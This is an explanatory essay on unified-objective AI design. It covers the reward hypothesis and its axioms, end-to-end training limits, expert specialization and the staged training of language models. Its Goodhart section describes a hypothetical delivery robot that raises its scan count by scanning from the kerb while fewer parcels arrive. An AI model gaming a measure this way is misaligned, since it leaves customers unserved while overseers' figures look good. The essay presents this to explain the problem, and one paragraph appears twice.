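# Building an AI whose every part serves one objective

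## What it means for every part of an AI to serve one objective

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually has several parts. For example, one part might turn camera images into a list of objects, another might predict what will happen next, and another might choose actions. In a modular system, the parts are separable and have fixed interfaces, and engineers develop and test each part for its own job. Engineers can also pick a single measure of success for the whole system and try to make every part work towards it. A system whose parts all serve one specified measure is a unified-objective system.

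A single objective is attractive because it might settle how an AI's parts fit together. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) give the board game Go as an example in *Reward is enough*. Researchers first treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had great trouble combining the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead had one objective, to maximize a signal that stayed at 0 until the last move and then gave +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The skills it learned were already integrated. But Go is a small, tidy environment. *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's (2019) survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, still includes "how to be *one unified agent*".

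### A delivery robot and some vocabulary

A robot that carries parcels across a city might have several subsystems, meaning parts with their own inputs, outputs and jobs. Its perception subsystem finds kerbs, doors and pedestrians in camera images. A traffic forecaster predicts how busy each street will be, a route planner chooses the way, and a gripper picks parcels up and sets them down.

An objective is a function that scores outcomes, and engineers build or train a system to raise that score. When they want to lower the number, as with prediction error, they call it a loss. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each parcel that arrives intact and loses 30 for each one it crushes. A policy is the rule that takes what the robot has observed so far and returns an action. A value function gives the expected total score from a given situation under a given policy. With two parcels on board,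 each with a 90% chance of arriving intact and a 10% chance of being crushed, the value is 2 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30) = 12 points. Many designs also count later points slightly less than earlier ones, multiplying by a discount factor $\gamma$ at each step.

Most modern parts are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the score would change if that parameter rose slightly. If the gradient for a grip-force setting is +2, raising the setting by 0.1 should add about 0.2 points. Training consists of many such small adjustments. In supervised learning, they bring the network's answers closer to correct answers that somebody has supplied, such as the marked positions of pedestrians in images. In reinforcement learning, the system acts without supplied answers, receives a number called the reward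 after each step, and adjusts its policy by trial and error to raise the total reward.

### Three ways for a part to serve an objective

"Serve" is a loose word, and it's easy to prove something about one meaning and then assert it about another.

A part can serve the objective by training, which means engineers adjusted its parameters using the objective's score. The gripper serves this way if a learning algorithm changed its parameters over thousands of deliveries to raise the points total. A part can also serve by representation, which means it holds a description of the objective and uses it to choose outputs. A route planner that estimates the points each route would earn and picks the highest does this, even if a programmer wrote every line by hand. Finally, a part can serve by contribution, which requires only that the score would drop if someone removed the part.

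The camera driver is the small program that turns the sensor's electrical readings into image files. It wasn't trained on deliveries, contains no numerical value for a crushed parcel, and would work just as well in a burglar alarm. But the robot can't see without it, so the driver serves the objective only by contribution. Anyone who claims that literally every part of a machine serves one objective therefore either means contribution, at least for parts like the driver, or is leaving such parts out. Silver and colleagues leave them out explicitly, defining the agent as only the entity that makes decisions and treating its sensors and body as part of the environment.

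A part can also serve the objective in one of the three ways but not another. A forecaster trained on delivery scores in one city may lower the score in another, so training on the objective doesn't guarantee that a part contributes to it. A planner can have the right objective written into it but still plan badly because its map is ten years out of date. A gripper trained on the points total may learn only reflexes, with no internal representation of points. (Training can also give a model a different goal, called a learned objective.) Evolution is a familiar example of training without representation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, note that evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, but the animals it produces are driven by hunger, thirst, pain and social contact and need not store reproduction as a goal.

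### Behaving as if there were one objective

People also claim that the machine as a whole behaves as if it maximized one function. This claim has a respectable mathematical basis in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved about choices between gambles. If a set of preferences meets four consistency conditions, there is a function whose average value ranks all the gambles in the same order as the preferences do. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem for learning machines.

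That theorem doesn't concern parts. If an engineer wrote out the best action for every situation the robot could meet, the robot would behave as a perfect maximizer of points, though no part of it was trained on the points or represents them. It might also carry an unconnected thermometer that does not help it earn points.

The inference fails in the other direction as well. Give the robot three route planners. All three trained on the delivery score, all three compute it when they choose, and each improves deliveries on average. They differ only in their traffic forecasts, and the robot settles disagreements by majority vote. One morning they rank routes A, B and C like this:

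- planner 1: A, then B, then C
- planner 2: B, then C, then A
- planner 3: C, then A, then B

The robot chooses route A over B by two votes to one. It also chooses B over C, and C over A. No function that assigns scores to routes can reproduce those choices, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. So the robot doesn't behave as if it maximized any such function, even though every part serves the objective in every sense.

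Scoring each choice together with the menu of options it came from would rescue the claim, but a function that flexible fits any behaviour. Silver and colleagues grant that, in principle, a reward chosen for the purpose can encode any behaviour. For example, a parked robot maximizes the number of minutes it spends parked. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds a similar view about goals in general. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, he thinks we should credit a system with a goal when doing so helps us understand its behaviour. That rule is sensible for observers, but for a designer the "as if" claim has content only if somebody fixes the function in advance.

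### Modular structure is a separate question

The number of parts in a system doesn't determine how many objectives it has, so a modular system of many small programs can still serve a single objective. In the table, a part counts as serving an objective if it was trained on that objective or, where there is no training, if engineers tested it against that objective.

| | One objective | Several objectives |
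|---|---|---|
| **Separable parts** | A modular stack trained jointly: perception, forecaster and planner stay distinct, and the delivery score adjusts all of them | A hand-built pipeline: perception must recognise pedestrians, the forecaster must match traffic counts, the gripper must not break eggs |
| **A single network** | A game-playing network trained towards winning, such as AlphaZero's | A network trained on several objectives in turn, such as a language model that learns to predict text, then to give answers people rate highly, then to solve problems with checkable answers |

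End-to-end training adjusts all the parts at once using the error of the final output. The parts can remain separate, as the upper left cell of the table shows. The boundaries between the table's categories are slightly blurry. AlphaZero is the standard example of a single network, but it isn't quite one, because it pairs its network with a hand-written search program. The parts of a good pipeline also all serve the delivery score by contribution, since engineers chose the tests with deliveries in mind.

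Designs in the upper right cell have a long history in AI. Silver and colleagues place "unified cognitive architectures" there, programs that combine separate methods for perception, motor control and so on. They object that these architectures offer no single goal to which the components contribute. (Comprehensive AI services, a proposal to get general ability from many narrow systems, would be a similar design on a very large scale.) Yet their own hypothesis does not specify an agent's internal structure. They allow the agent to split its work into learning a model, predicting value and planning, so an argument for one objective does not by itself rule out modules.

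### Can one number express what a designer wants?

All of this assumes that the designer can write down an objective. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that this is always possible, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what has to be true for the hypothesis to hold. They take a goal to be a preference ordering over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can then capture the goal if and only if the ordering meets five axioms:

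1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

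The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth is new, and it is what lets the total break up into steps. If $u$ is the worth of a history, $t$ its first step and $h$ the rest, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Without the fifth axiom, the change in $u$ at each step still serves as a reward. But computing it may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened, which no real robot has. The result also covers the case that matters here, in which a designer holds the preferences and a separate machine receives the rewards.

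Not all of these axioms are harmless. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to taking completeness for granted, because a person may find happiness and justice incomparable, which is different from finding them equally good. Independence rules out an ordinary kind of instruction, such as telling a robot to deliver as many parcels as it can while crushing no more than one a day on average. Suppose plan A delivers 10 parcels a day and crushes 1, plan B delivers 14 and crushes 2, and plan C delivers 6 and crushes none. A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. But suppose the robot flips a fair coin each morning to choose between C and one of the other plans. Mixing C with A averages 8 delivered and 0.5 crushed, while mixing C with B averages 10 delivered and 1 crushed. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B is better. Mixing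 in C has reversed the preference between A and B, and no single reward reproduces that reversal. Bowling and colleagues give a case with the same structure and conclude that goals with constraints do not always fit their definition.

The fifth axiom fails in even plainer cases. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend on the current situation and action but not on the past. They prove that such rewards can't express the task "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. To see why with a smaller version, suppose a city council wants the robot to use the pavement on one of two streets and the road on the other, and doesn't care which street gets which. Write $p_1, q_1$ for the rewards of pavement and road on the first street and $p_2, q_2$ for the second. The permitted patterns earn $p_1+q_2$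 and $q_1+p_2$, and the forbidden ones earn $p_1+p_2$ and $q_1+q_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the forbidden patterns can't both score lower than the permitted ones.

To measure how often a task has no suitable reward, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, typically with four situations and three actions. They checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In nearly all their settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know where a robot will be used may therefore be unable to choose one reward that works in every possible location.

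I wouldn't call this a refutation, and Bowling and colleagues don't either. If the robot remembers what it did on the first street, and that memory counts as part of its situation, it is easy to write a reward for the council's rule.

None of this refutes the reward hypothesis. If the robot remembers what it did on the first street, and that memory counts as part of its situation, a reward for the council's rule is easy to write. Several reward numbers can also express goals that one can't. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of non-random policies, some collection of reward numbers can pick it out, though Bowling and colleagues point out that expressing more than a single reward can means giving up at least one axiom.

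### One reward or several

Unlike the reward hypothesis, "Reward is enough" claims that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximizing one reward in a rich environment. Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, predict mess from conversation and encourage young children to make less of it. They don't guarantee how quickly intelligence or these abilities would emerge.

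Vamplew and colleagues accept the use of reward but object to reducing it to a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for both. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme routes gets a weighted average of at least 5 and the balanced route gets 4, so a designer who prefers the balanced route can't choose weights that select it.

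This is correct, but it is an objection to weighted sums more than to single numbers. If each route is scored by the lower of its two marks, the balanced one scores highest. The problem returns when speed and safety add up over a whole day, because the lower of two daily totals can't be split into a reward for each step unless the robot keeps running totals.

Vamplew and colleagues also cite strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. These priorities violate continuity, and in general no single number can represent them. They also have the strange consequence that a robot that strictly put safety first would never leave the depot, because every trip carries some risk.

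Their practical argument seems stronger to me than either of these.

A robot that has learned from separate scores for speed, energy and damage can adjust its behaviour almost at once when its owner's priorities change, while a robot that has only received the total has to learn again. But this dispute is about the form of the objective. Every part of a robot could serve the same objective whether it is a list of scores or a single score.

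### Goodhart's law

Even when one number can express an objective, it may be the wrong number to optimize. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure of a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimizes the measure hard.

Suppose the robot's owner can't see whether customers have their parcels, and so counts how many parcels the robot scans as delivered before noon. At first the robot scans at the door. It makes 80 scans a day, and 76 of those parcels reach their customers. With further training on the scan count, the robot learns to scan from the kerb, which is quicker. Scans rise to 99 a day, and the number of parcels that reach customers falls to 60.

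If every part trains on that count, every part shifts towards the kerb. The planner favours streets with good scanning range, and the gripper stops placing parcels carefully at the door. In a hand-built pipeline, the gripper would still have to pass its own test of setting parcels down. That test is also imperfect, but it is unlikely to have the same flaws as the count. Choosing the right measure therefore matters more when every part trains on it.

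Silver and colleagues suggest that almost any reward could produce intelligence. In their example, an agent receives a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects, and to maximize that reward it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues liken this example to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Both readings can be right, since a reward that makes an agent intelligent could also make it dangerous.

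### A mind without a single objective

The classic description of the alternative is *The Society of Mind* (1986), by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He had watched researchers build programs that played chess, proved theorems or recognised printed characters, but none could do another's job. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, he says the book tried to solve the problem of getting such programs to cooperate.

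Minsky's answer was to build a mind from many small processes, which he called agents. *Examining the Society of Mind* compares each one to a simple subroutine in a computer program. Agents join into larger societies without a central self to direct them, and they also conflict. Lecture slides from MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015) describe Minsky's principle of noncompromise, which holds that the longer an agent's subordinates conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, until others take control. In one of his examples, a professor's WORK agent holds off SLEEP by arousing ANGER, without anything weighing work against sleep on a common scale.

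Minsky offered this as a sketch of how minds might work, and later experiments haven't settled whether brains have any common scale. Vamplew and colleagues, who argue that brains have no single objective, allow that something like a common scale may exist in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that seems to assign values to possible rewards. But the relative values there change with the animal's needs, so food counts for more when it is hungry and drink when it is thirsty.

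## Training all the parts together on one objective

The most direct way to make every part serve one objective is to train all the parts together on it, which is called end-to-end training. For neural networks, engineers do this with backpropagation, an algorithm that starts from the loss and works backwards through the parts, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter. Backpropagation is a form of credit assignment, which means working out how much each part contributed to a result.

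### A chain of two parts

Suppose the delivery robot has only two parts, with one parameter each. Perception turns a sensor reading $x$ into an estimate $p = w_1x$ of the free distance ahead, and the planner turns that estimate into a speed $u = w_2p$. The right speed is $y$ and the loss is $(u-y)^2$. With $x=1$, $w_1=2$, $w_2=0.5$ and $y=2$, perception outputs 2, the planner outputs 1, and the loss is 1.

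Backpropagation begins at the output. The slope of the loss with respect to the speed is $2(u-y) = -2$, so a slightly higher speed would lower the loss. The planner's parameter changes the speed at a rate of $p = 2$, which makes its gradient $-2 \times 2 = -4$. To reach perception, the algorithm first multiplies $-2$ by the planner's own slope, $w_2 = 0.5$, and gets $-1$. Perception's parameter changes $p$ at a rate of $x = 1$, so its gradient is also $-1$:

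$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 2(u-y)\,p = -4, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = 2(u-y)\,w_2\,x = -1$$

Training then moves each parameter a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ becomes 2.1 and $w_2$ becomes 0.9, so the speed rises to 1.89 and the loss falls to about 0.01, without anyone having to supply a correct value for $p$. A single backward pass computes the gradients for any number of parameters, which makes the method practical for networks with billions of them.

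The formula for perception's gradient contains $w_2$, a parameter of the planner. The table shows what happens when parameters are zero.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Speed | Loss | Gradient for $w_1$ | Gradient for $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With $w_2 = 0$, the planner does not use perception's output, so perception gets no training signal, however bad its estimates are. A part learns only to the extent that later parts use its output. The planner still learns, and after one step perception starts to learn too. If both parameters are zero, neither part gets a signal and training never starts.

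Something similar happens in very large networks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on a language model with 120 billion parameters, describes how some connections between pairs of consecutive layers shrank towards zero on both sides. By the end of pre-training, the gradient was exactly zero for 7% of the model's parameters. Rounding seems to be part of the cause. NVIDIA trained the model with 4-bit numbers, which produced about three times as many zero gradients as 16-bit numbers in a comparison on a smaller model. The finished model still did well on standard tests, so a network can apparently waste some of its parts without failing.

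### Steps that pass no gradient back

Backpropagation needs a nonzero slope at every step, and many useful steps don't have one. Suppose the perception module reports a pedestrian whenever its internal score exceeds 0.5. Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the report, so the slope is zero and no signal gets back to the parameters that produced the score. The same problem arises when a system looks up a route in a database or runs a piece of code.

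Engineers can replace the hard step with a smooth curve, but this doesn't always help. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) reports a test of this on a staircase function with 55 steps. The smooth version was still nearly flat in most places, and training was much slower and sometimes failed completely. An update rule that did not rely on the staircase's slope solved the problem efficiently.

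Reinforcement learning is a more general way around the obstacle. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the version that developers now use for language models. The model generates answers, a separate program checks them, and training updates the model from the resulting rewards without needing the slope of the checking program. One common method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. If two of four answers pass, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and training makes the two above-average answers more likely.

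The drawback is that the model gets a signal only about things it already tries. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open language model, gives an example. The model rarely called tools when it was set to write out its reasoning first, so training in that mode had little tool use to reward. (Designers can also give such a part a local reward, a score for its own output.)

### Gradients that carry almost no information

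Training can fail even when every step has a gradient. In the main experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of small images, each showing one straight line that either rose or fell. The task was to say whether the number of falling lines was odd or even. One network scored each image, and a second network combined the scores.

The researchers trained this pair in two ways. End-to-end training used only the final answer, while step-by-step training also used the correct label for each image. Step-by-step training reached a good solution within 2,500 updates. End-to-end training worked for one or two images per set but failed completely for three or more, even with 20,000 updates.

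Three images are so much harder because knowing that an odd number of lines fall helps the first network classify one image only if it can already classify the other two, which it can't do while it is still guessing. For a simplified version of the task, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of images grows. They also measured the gradients in the real experiment and found that noise swamped the signal with three or more images. For a related problem, in which the answer depends on whether an unknown subset of the inputs contains an odd number of ones, they proved that gradients are uninformative whatever network one uses, so a bigger network would not help.

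In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) found that training all the parts together can fail even on almost trivial tasks. He built a small module that had to copy one of ten symbols through a bottleneck of four units, then stacked several copies. A single module learned easily. Each extra module multiplied the training effort by about ten, and with five modules, eight out of ten runs had not solved the task after a billion gradient computations. He also stacked these modules on top of a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy on its own. With four modules on top, the combined network did not learn at all, even when the digit recogniser started with well-tuned filters.

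He attributes this to the dependence in the formula for $w_1$. The signal to each part passes through every later part, so no part gets a useful direction while all of them are untrained.

Glasmachers also tested a case closer to the delivery robot. A simulated robot on a small grid had to choose five moves in advance. A world model predicted the result of each move, and an action selector used those predictions to pick the moves. When he trained both together, the robot learned the task in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, it ended up turning on the spot, which avoids penalties but never reaches the goal. Either part learned without trouble when the other already worked well, so he suggested training the world model first, on random moves.

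However, this experiment is weaker evidence against a single objective than it seems, because the world model learned from observed outcomes and only the action selector learned from the predicted reward. Training two dependent parts at the same time caused the problem, and the same problem could occur in a modular system.

### How many examples it takes

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua gave a purely mathematical argument that end-to-end systems can need exponentially more data than modular ones. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

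Suppose testers want to know whether a self-driving car fails on one trip in a million or on two. Even at the higher rate, the car would fail only once every half a million trips on average, so they can't tell the two rates apart with far fewer trips than that. In general, checking a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ by looking only at the final output takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, and training the system is likely to take far more.

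With separate parts, testers can instead multiply the probabilities of individual failures. Suppose an accident happens only if three things go wrong together, and each goes wrong once in a million times. If the three failures are nearly independent, the chance of an accident is about $10^{-18}$, and testers can establish this from several million examples without seeing an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call failures nearly independent if earlier ones multiply the probability of the next by at most a factor $c$. With $c = 1.1$, the probability of all three failures together is at most about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$.

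The argument depends on the size of $c$. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle one time in a million. But if heavy snow causes half of each sensor's misses and always blinds both, they miss together at least one time in 2,000, and $c$ is at least 500. Testers can measure $c$ only by observing joint failures, which again takes a lot of driving. Multiplying the failure rates would also work for two complete end-to-end networks, one using the camera and one using the radar, if either could stop the car and their failures were independent. The argument therefore supports independent safeguards, whether or not the system is divided into modules.

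More recent theory finds a smaller gap between learning from every step and learning from the final answer alone. It covers systems that reach an answer by applying the same learned rule many times, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning word by word. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for a very broad class of rules, learners that see every step need a number of examples that doesn't grow with the number of steps. Learners that see only the final answer may need a number that grows in proportion to the steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves an upper limit that is also proportional to the number of steps, though with a large constant. So the gap in this setting is linear, whereas the 2016 argument found an exponential one.

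End-to-end learning can need fewer examples than learning each step separately. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs rules that take many examples to learn one step at a time, but whose final output after two steps is always the same. A learner that only has to get the final output right therefore needs no examples. The construction is artificial, but it illustrates a real advantage of end-to-end training, which never has to learn distinctions that don't affect the final output.

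Computation may be a worse problem than data. According to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), even for chains of very simple classifiers, learning from final answers is computationally hard under standard assumptions, while learning to predict each next step is efficient. This fits Glasmachers' 2017 experiments, in which stacked modules failed even when trained on every possible input.

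### No test for a single part

A fourth obstacle is that end-to-end training can succeed and still leave individual parts wrong. In the two-part robot, the loss is zero whenever $w_1w_2 = 2$. One solution is $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$. Another is $w_1 = -4$ and $w_2 = -0.5$. In the second, perception outputs distances that are negative and four times too large, and the planner corrects for both errors. Both robots drive perfectly, but an engineer who checked the second robot's perception against a tape measure would reject it, and its planner would be unsafe in another robot.

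Glasmachers makes the same point about large systems. Training does not force a part labeled "vision" to do vision and nothing else, and it is hard to check afterwards whether it does. Engineers can keep the part to its role by adding a second loss that compares its output with measured distances. That output then has a meaning that the robot's parts share and people can test, but the system no longer trains on one objective.

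### What larger models have changed

Backpropagation clearly works through very deep stacks. Glasmachers' stacked modules had a few hundred parameters, while the largest model in DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion, and its developers trained it on 33 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

Part of the reason is that most modern networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the robot's planner computed $p + w_2p$ instead of $w_2p$, its slope would be $1 + w_2$, and perception would still get a full signal with $w_2 = 0$. DeepSeek-V4 uses a more elaborate version with several parallel streams that mix at every layer. Unrestricted mixing often made training numerically unstable, so DeepSeek requires the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1 in every row and column, which prevents the mixing from amplifying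 the signal as it moves forward or backward through the network.

Language models also get a much richer training signal than the networks of 2017. They receive a correct answer at every token, and many of their training texts contain worked solutions with the intermediate steps written out. This resembles the step-by-step training that succeeded where end-to-end training failed. When developers later train a model on final answers alone, its parts already work reasonably well, and Glasmachers' modules could learn under that same condition.

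The 2017 experiments are therefore no longer evidence that end-to-end training will break down as networks grow. But the mathematical results still hold, so a task whose only feedback is a single yes or no after many steps should be as hard for gradient methods as it was then if the network can't yet do any of the steps.

### Whether jointly trained modules specialize

Designers of modular networks usually hope that each module will take on its own job. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested whether this happens, using artificial tasks where they knew the right division of labour. Each example had a label naming one of several rules, such as a particular way of combining two numbers. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had as many modules as rules.

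The researchers trained about 20,000 models of four kinds. The first was a single undivided network. The second had modules and learned to choose among them using all the available information. The third learned to choose among its modules using only the rule label. In the fourth, the researchers assigned one module to each rule by hand.

The hand-assigned networks did best in most comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks beat the undivided ones, but often only slightly. They also divided the work badly, with some modules covering several rules and others hardly used, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules by the label alone helped only a little. The networks could represent the right division, but training on the final loss didn't produce it.

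The network's output is a weighted sum $\sum_m p_m y_m$, where $y_m$ is the output of module $m$ and $p_m$ is its weight. The gradient that reaches each module is multiplied by $p_m$, so a module with a weight near zero barely learns, stays bad, and keeps its low weight, much like perception when $w_2 = 0$.

Many of today's language models are a test of the same idea on a huge scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers each contain a set of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Nemotron 3 Super, for example, picks 22 of 512 for each token. Despite their name, the experts usually don't specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry.

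In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters and found that its experts specialized in things like prepositions and punctuation. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a given school or university subject, accuracy on exam questions in that subject fell by about 10 percentage points. Their own model, EMO, adds a rule that all the tokens in a document must choose from the same pool of experts. Groups of experts then formed around subjects such as mathematics and code, and the same cut lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. The rule seems to do little harm when EMO keeps all its experts, since it scored slightly below the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests and slightly above it on the other.

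Even where experts differ by subject, people may not be able to interpret the pattern. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) studied five models and traced the choice of experts to the geometry of the models' internal states, because the router sends similar states to similar experts. When different models solved the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

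Some evidence suggests that parts trained together can specialize. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) attributes some of the lack of specialization to an older way of spreading work evenly among experts, and reports that newer methods allow strong specialization by subject. This is compatible with the results on EMO, because an expert can be used more for mathematics than for history and still be useless for mathematics on its own. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) provides stronger evidence. A small network with no built-in modules, trained jointly on five related tasks, formed separate groups of connections for individual tasks. Keeping just one group preserved much of the accuracy on its task and reduced accuracy on the others.

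Joint training can therefore produce specialists. But the small network had a penalty that pushed its connections towards zero, and EMO had its rule about documents. Researchers added both to the task objective to get useful specialists, as Mittal and colleagues had concluded would be necessary.

### The several objectives of a language model

Large language models are the most successful networks that people train with backpropagation, but developers train them on several objectives, mostly one after another.

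The first stage, pre-training, teaches the model to predict text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as

$$J_{\text{PT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token contributes $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, and at 0.9 it contributes about $-0.11$, so training pushes the probability up. DeepSeek and NVIDIA also train their models to predict several tokens ahead, which is already a second objective.

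Mixture-of-experts models have further terms. Wang and colleagues give the full loss for EMO as

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \alpha L_{\text{balance}} + \beta L_{\text{router}}, \qquad L_{\text{balance}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i.$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and an even load, the balance term is $4 \times 4 \times (0.25 \times 0.25) = 1$. If one expert gets every token with probability 1, the term is 4. The last term keeps the router's raw scores from growing too large.

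The balance term is a part of the training signal with two purposes that can conflict. It stops the router from neglecting some experts, which would then get too little gradient to learn. Developers spread the experts over many machines, so the term also serves the hardware by keeping those machines evenly busy. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that good predictions may require an uneven load, so a balance term that is too strong interferes with learning to predict text.

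DeepSeek-V4 mostly uses a different method to balance work across experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes this method as adding an adjustable bonus to each expert's score and lowering it for overloaded experts, so balancing needs no gradient. DeepSeek-V4 also keeps a small balance loss. In the first few layers, a fixed formula assigns tokens to experts, so no objective trains that part of the routing.

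Pre-training produces a model that continues text. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to answer questions by imitating examples of good answers. The formula is almost the same as before, but it includes only the tokens of the answer, given the question.

The next stage is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Training on the pairs improved the model and gave a better starting point for the stage that followed. When the developers instead trained the model to imitate only the better answers from the same pairs, its scores fell on every test.

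That last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. Some developers prefer these tasks because the alternative is a second network that learns to predict human ratings, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that errors in such a network could drown out the useful signal. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single round of reinforcement learning that covers tasks as varied as software engineering, web search, office work, safety, chat and long documents. Every answer gets a reward, but the checks that produce the rewards are very different, and the mix of tasks determines how much each check matters.

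A defender of the single objective could fairly describe the Nemotron round and the EMO loss each as one weighted sum. The whole process doesn't fit that description, because each new stage replaces the previous loss and the order of the stages affects the result.

DeepSeek moved even further from joint training with *DeepSeek-V4*. The developers first made separate copies of the pre-trained model for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. They trained each copy separately through imitation and reinforcement learning, with rewards designed for its area. They then combined the copies by training one final model to match the output probabilities of all of them.

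## Giving each part a reward that agrees with the whole

Backpropagation can adjust a part only if a gradient reaches it, and in many AI products no gradient reaches most of the parts. A compound AI system is a product made of several models, tools and programs that pass results to one another. For example, a question-answering system might use one language model to rewrite the question, a search tool to fetch passages and a second language model to write the answer. Engineers improve the rewriter by changing its prompt, the written instructions it receives. They tune the search tool by choosing whether it returns 5 passages or 10. Neither choice has a gradient, and if the models run on another company's servers, the engineers can't change their parameters.

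They can still score the final answer. The problem is then to turn that one score into a useful local reward for each part.

### What a local reward has to do

The simplest solution is to give every part the whole system's score. The parts then can't have conflicting goals, but they may learn extremely slowly. Suppose a company runs 100 delivery robots, and each robot's daily score varies randomly by about 3 points. One robot tries a new route that is worth 2 extra points a day. If it receives its own score, it needs about 18 days on each route before the difference between the averages is twice the random error. If it receives the fleet's total score, the reward varies randomly by about 30 points, and it needs about 1,800 days on each route.

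Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert studied this problem at NASA for what they called collectives, groups of learning agents whose designer cares about one overall score. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, set out two requirements for an agent's reward:

- It should be factored. With the other agents' actions held fixed, a change in this agent's action should raise its reward only when it raises the overall score.
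- It should be learnable. The reward should depend mostly on what this agent does and as little as possible on what the others do.

The fleet total is perfectly factored but hard to learn from. A robot can learn easily from its own score, but that score may not be factored, since the robot could raise it by taking parcels another robot was about to deliver. In general, no set of rewards can be both factored and completely free of the other agents' influence, so designers have to look for a good compromise.

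### Difference rewards

One such compromise is the difference reward, which compares the overall score with what the score would have been without the agent:

$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{all without } i)$$

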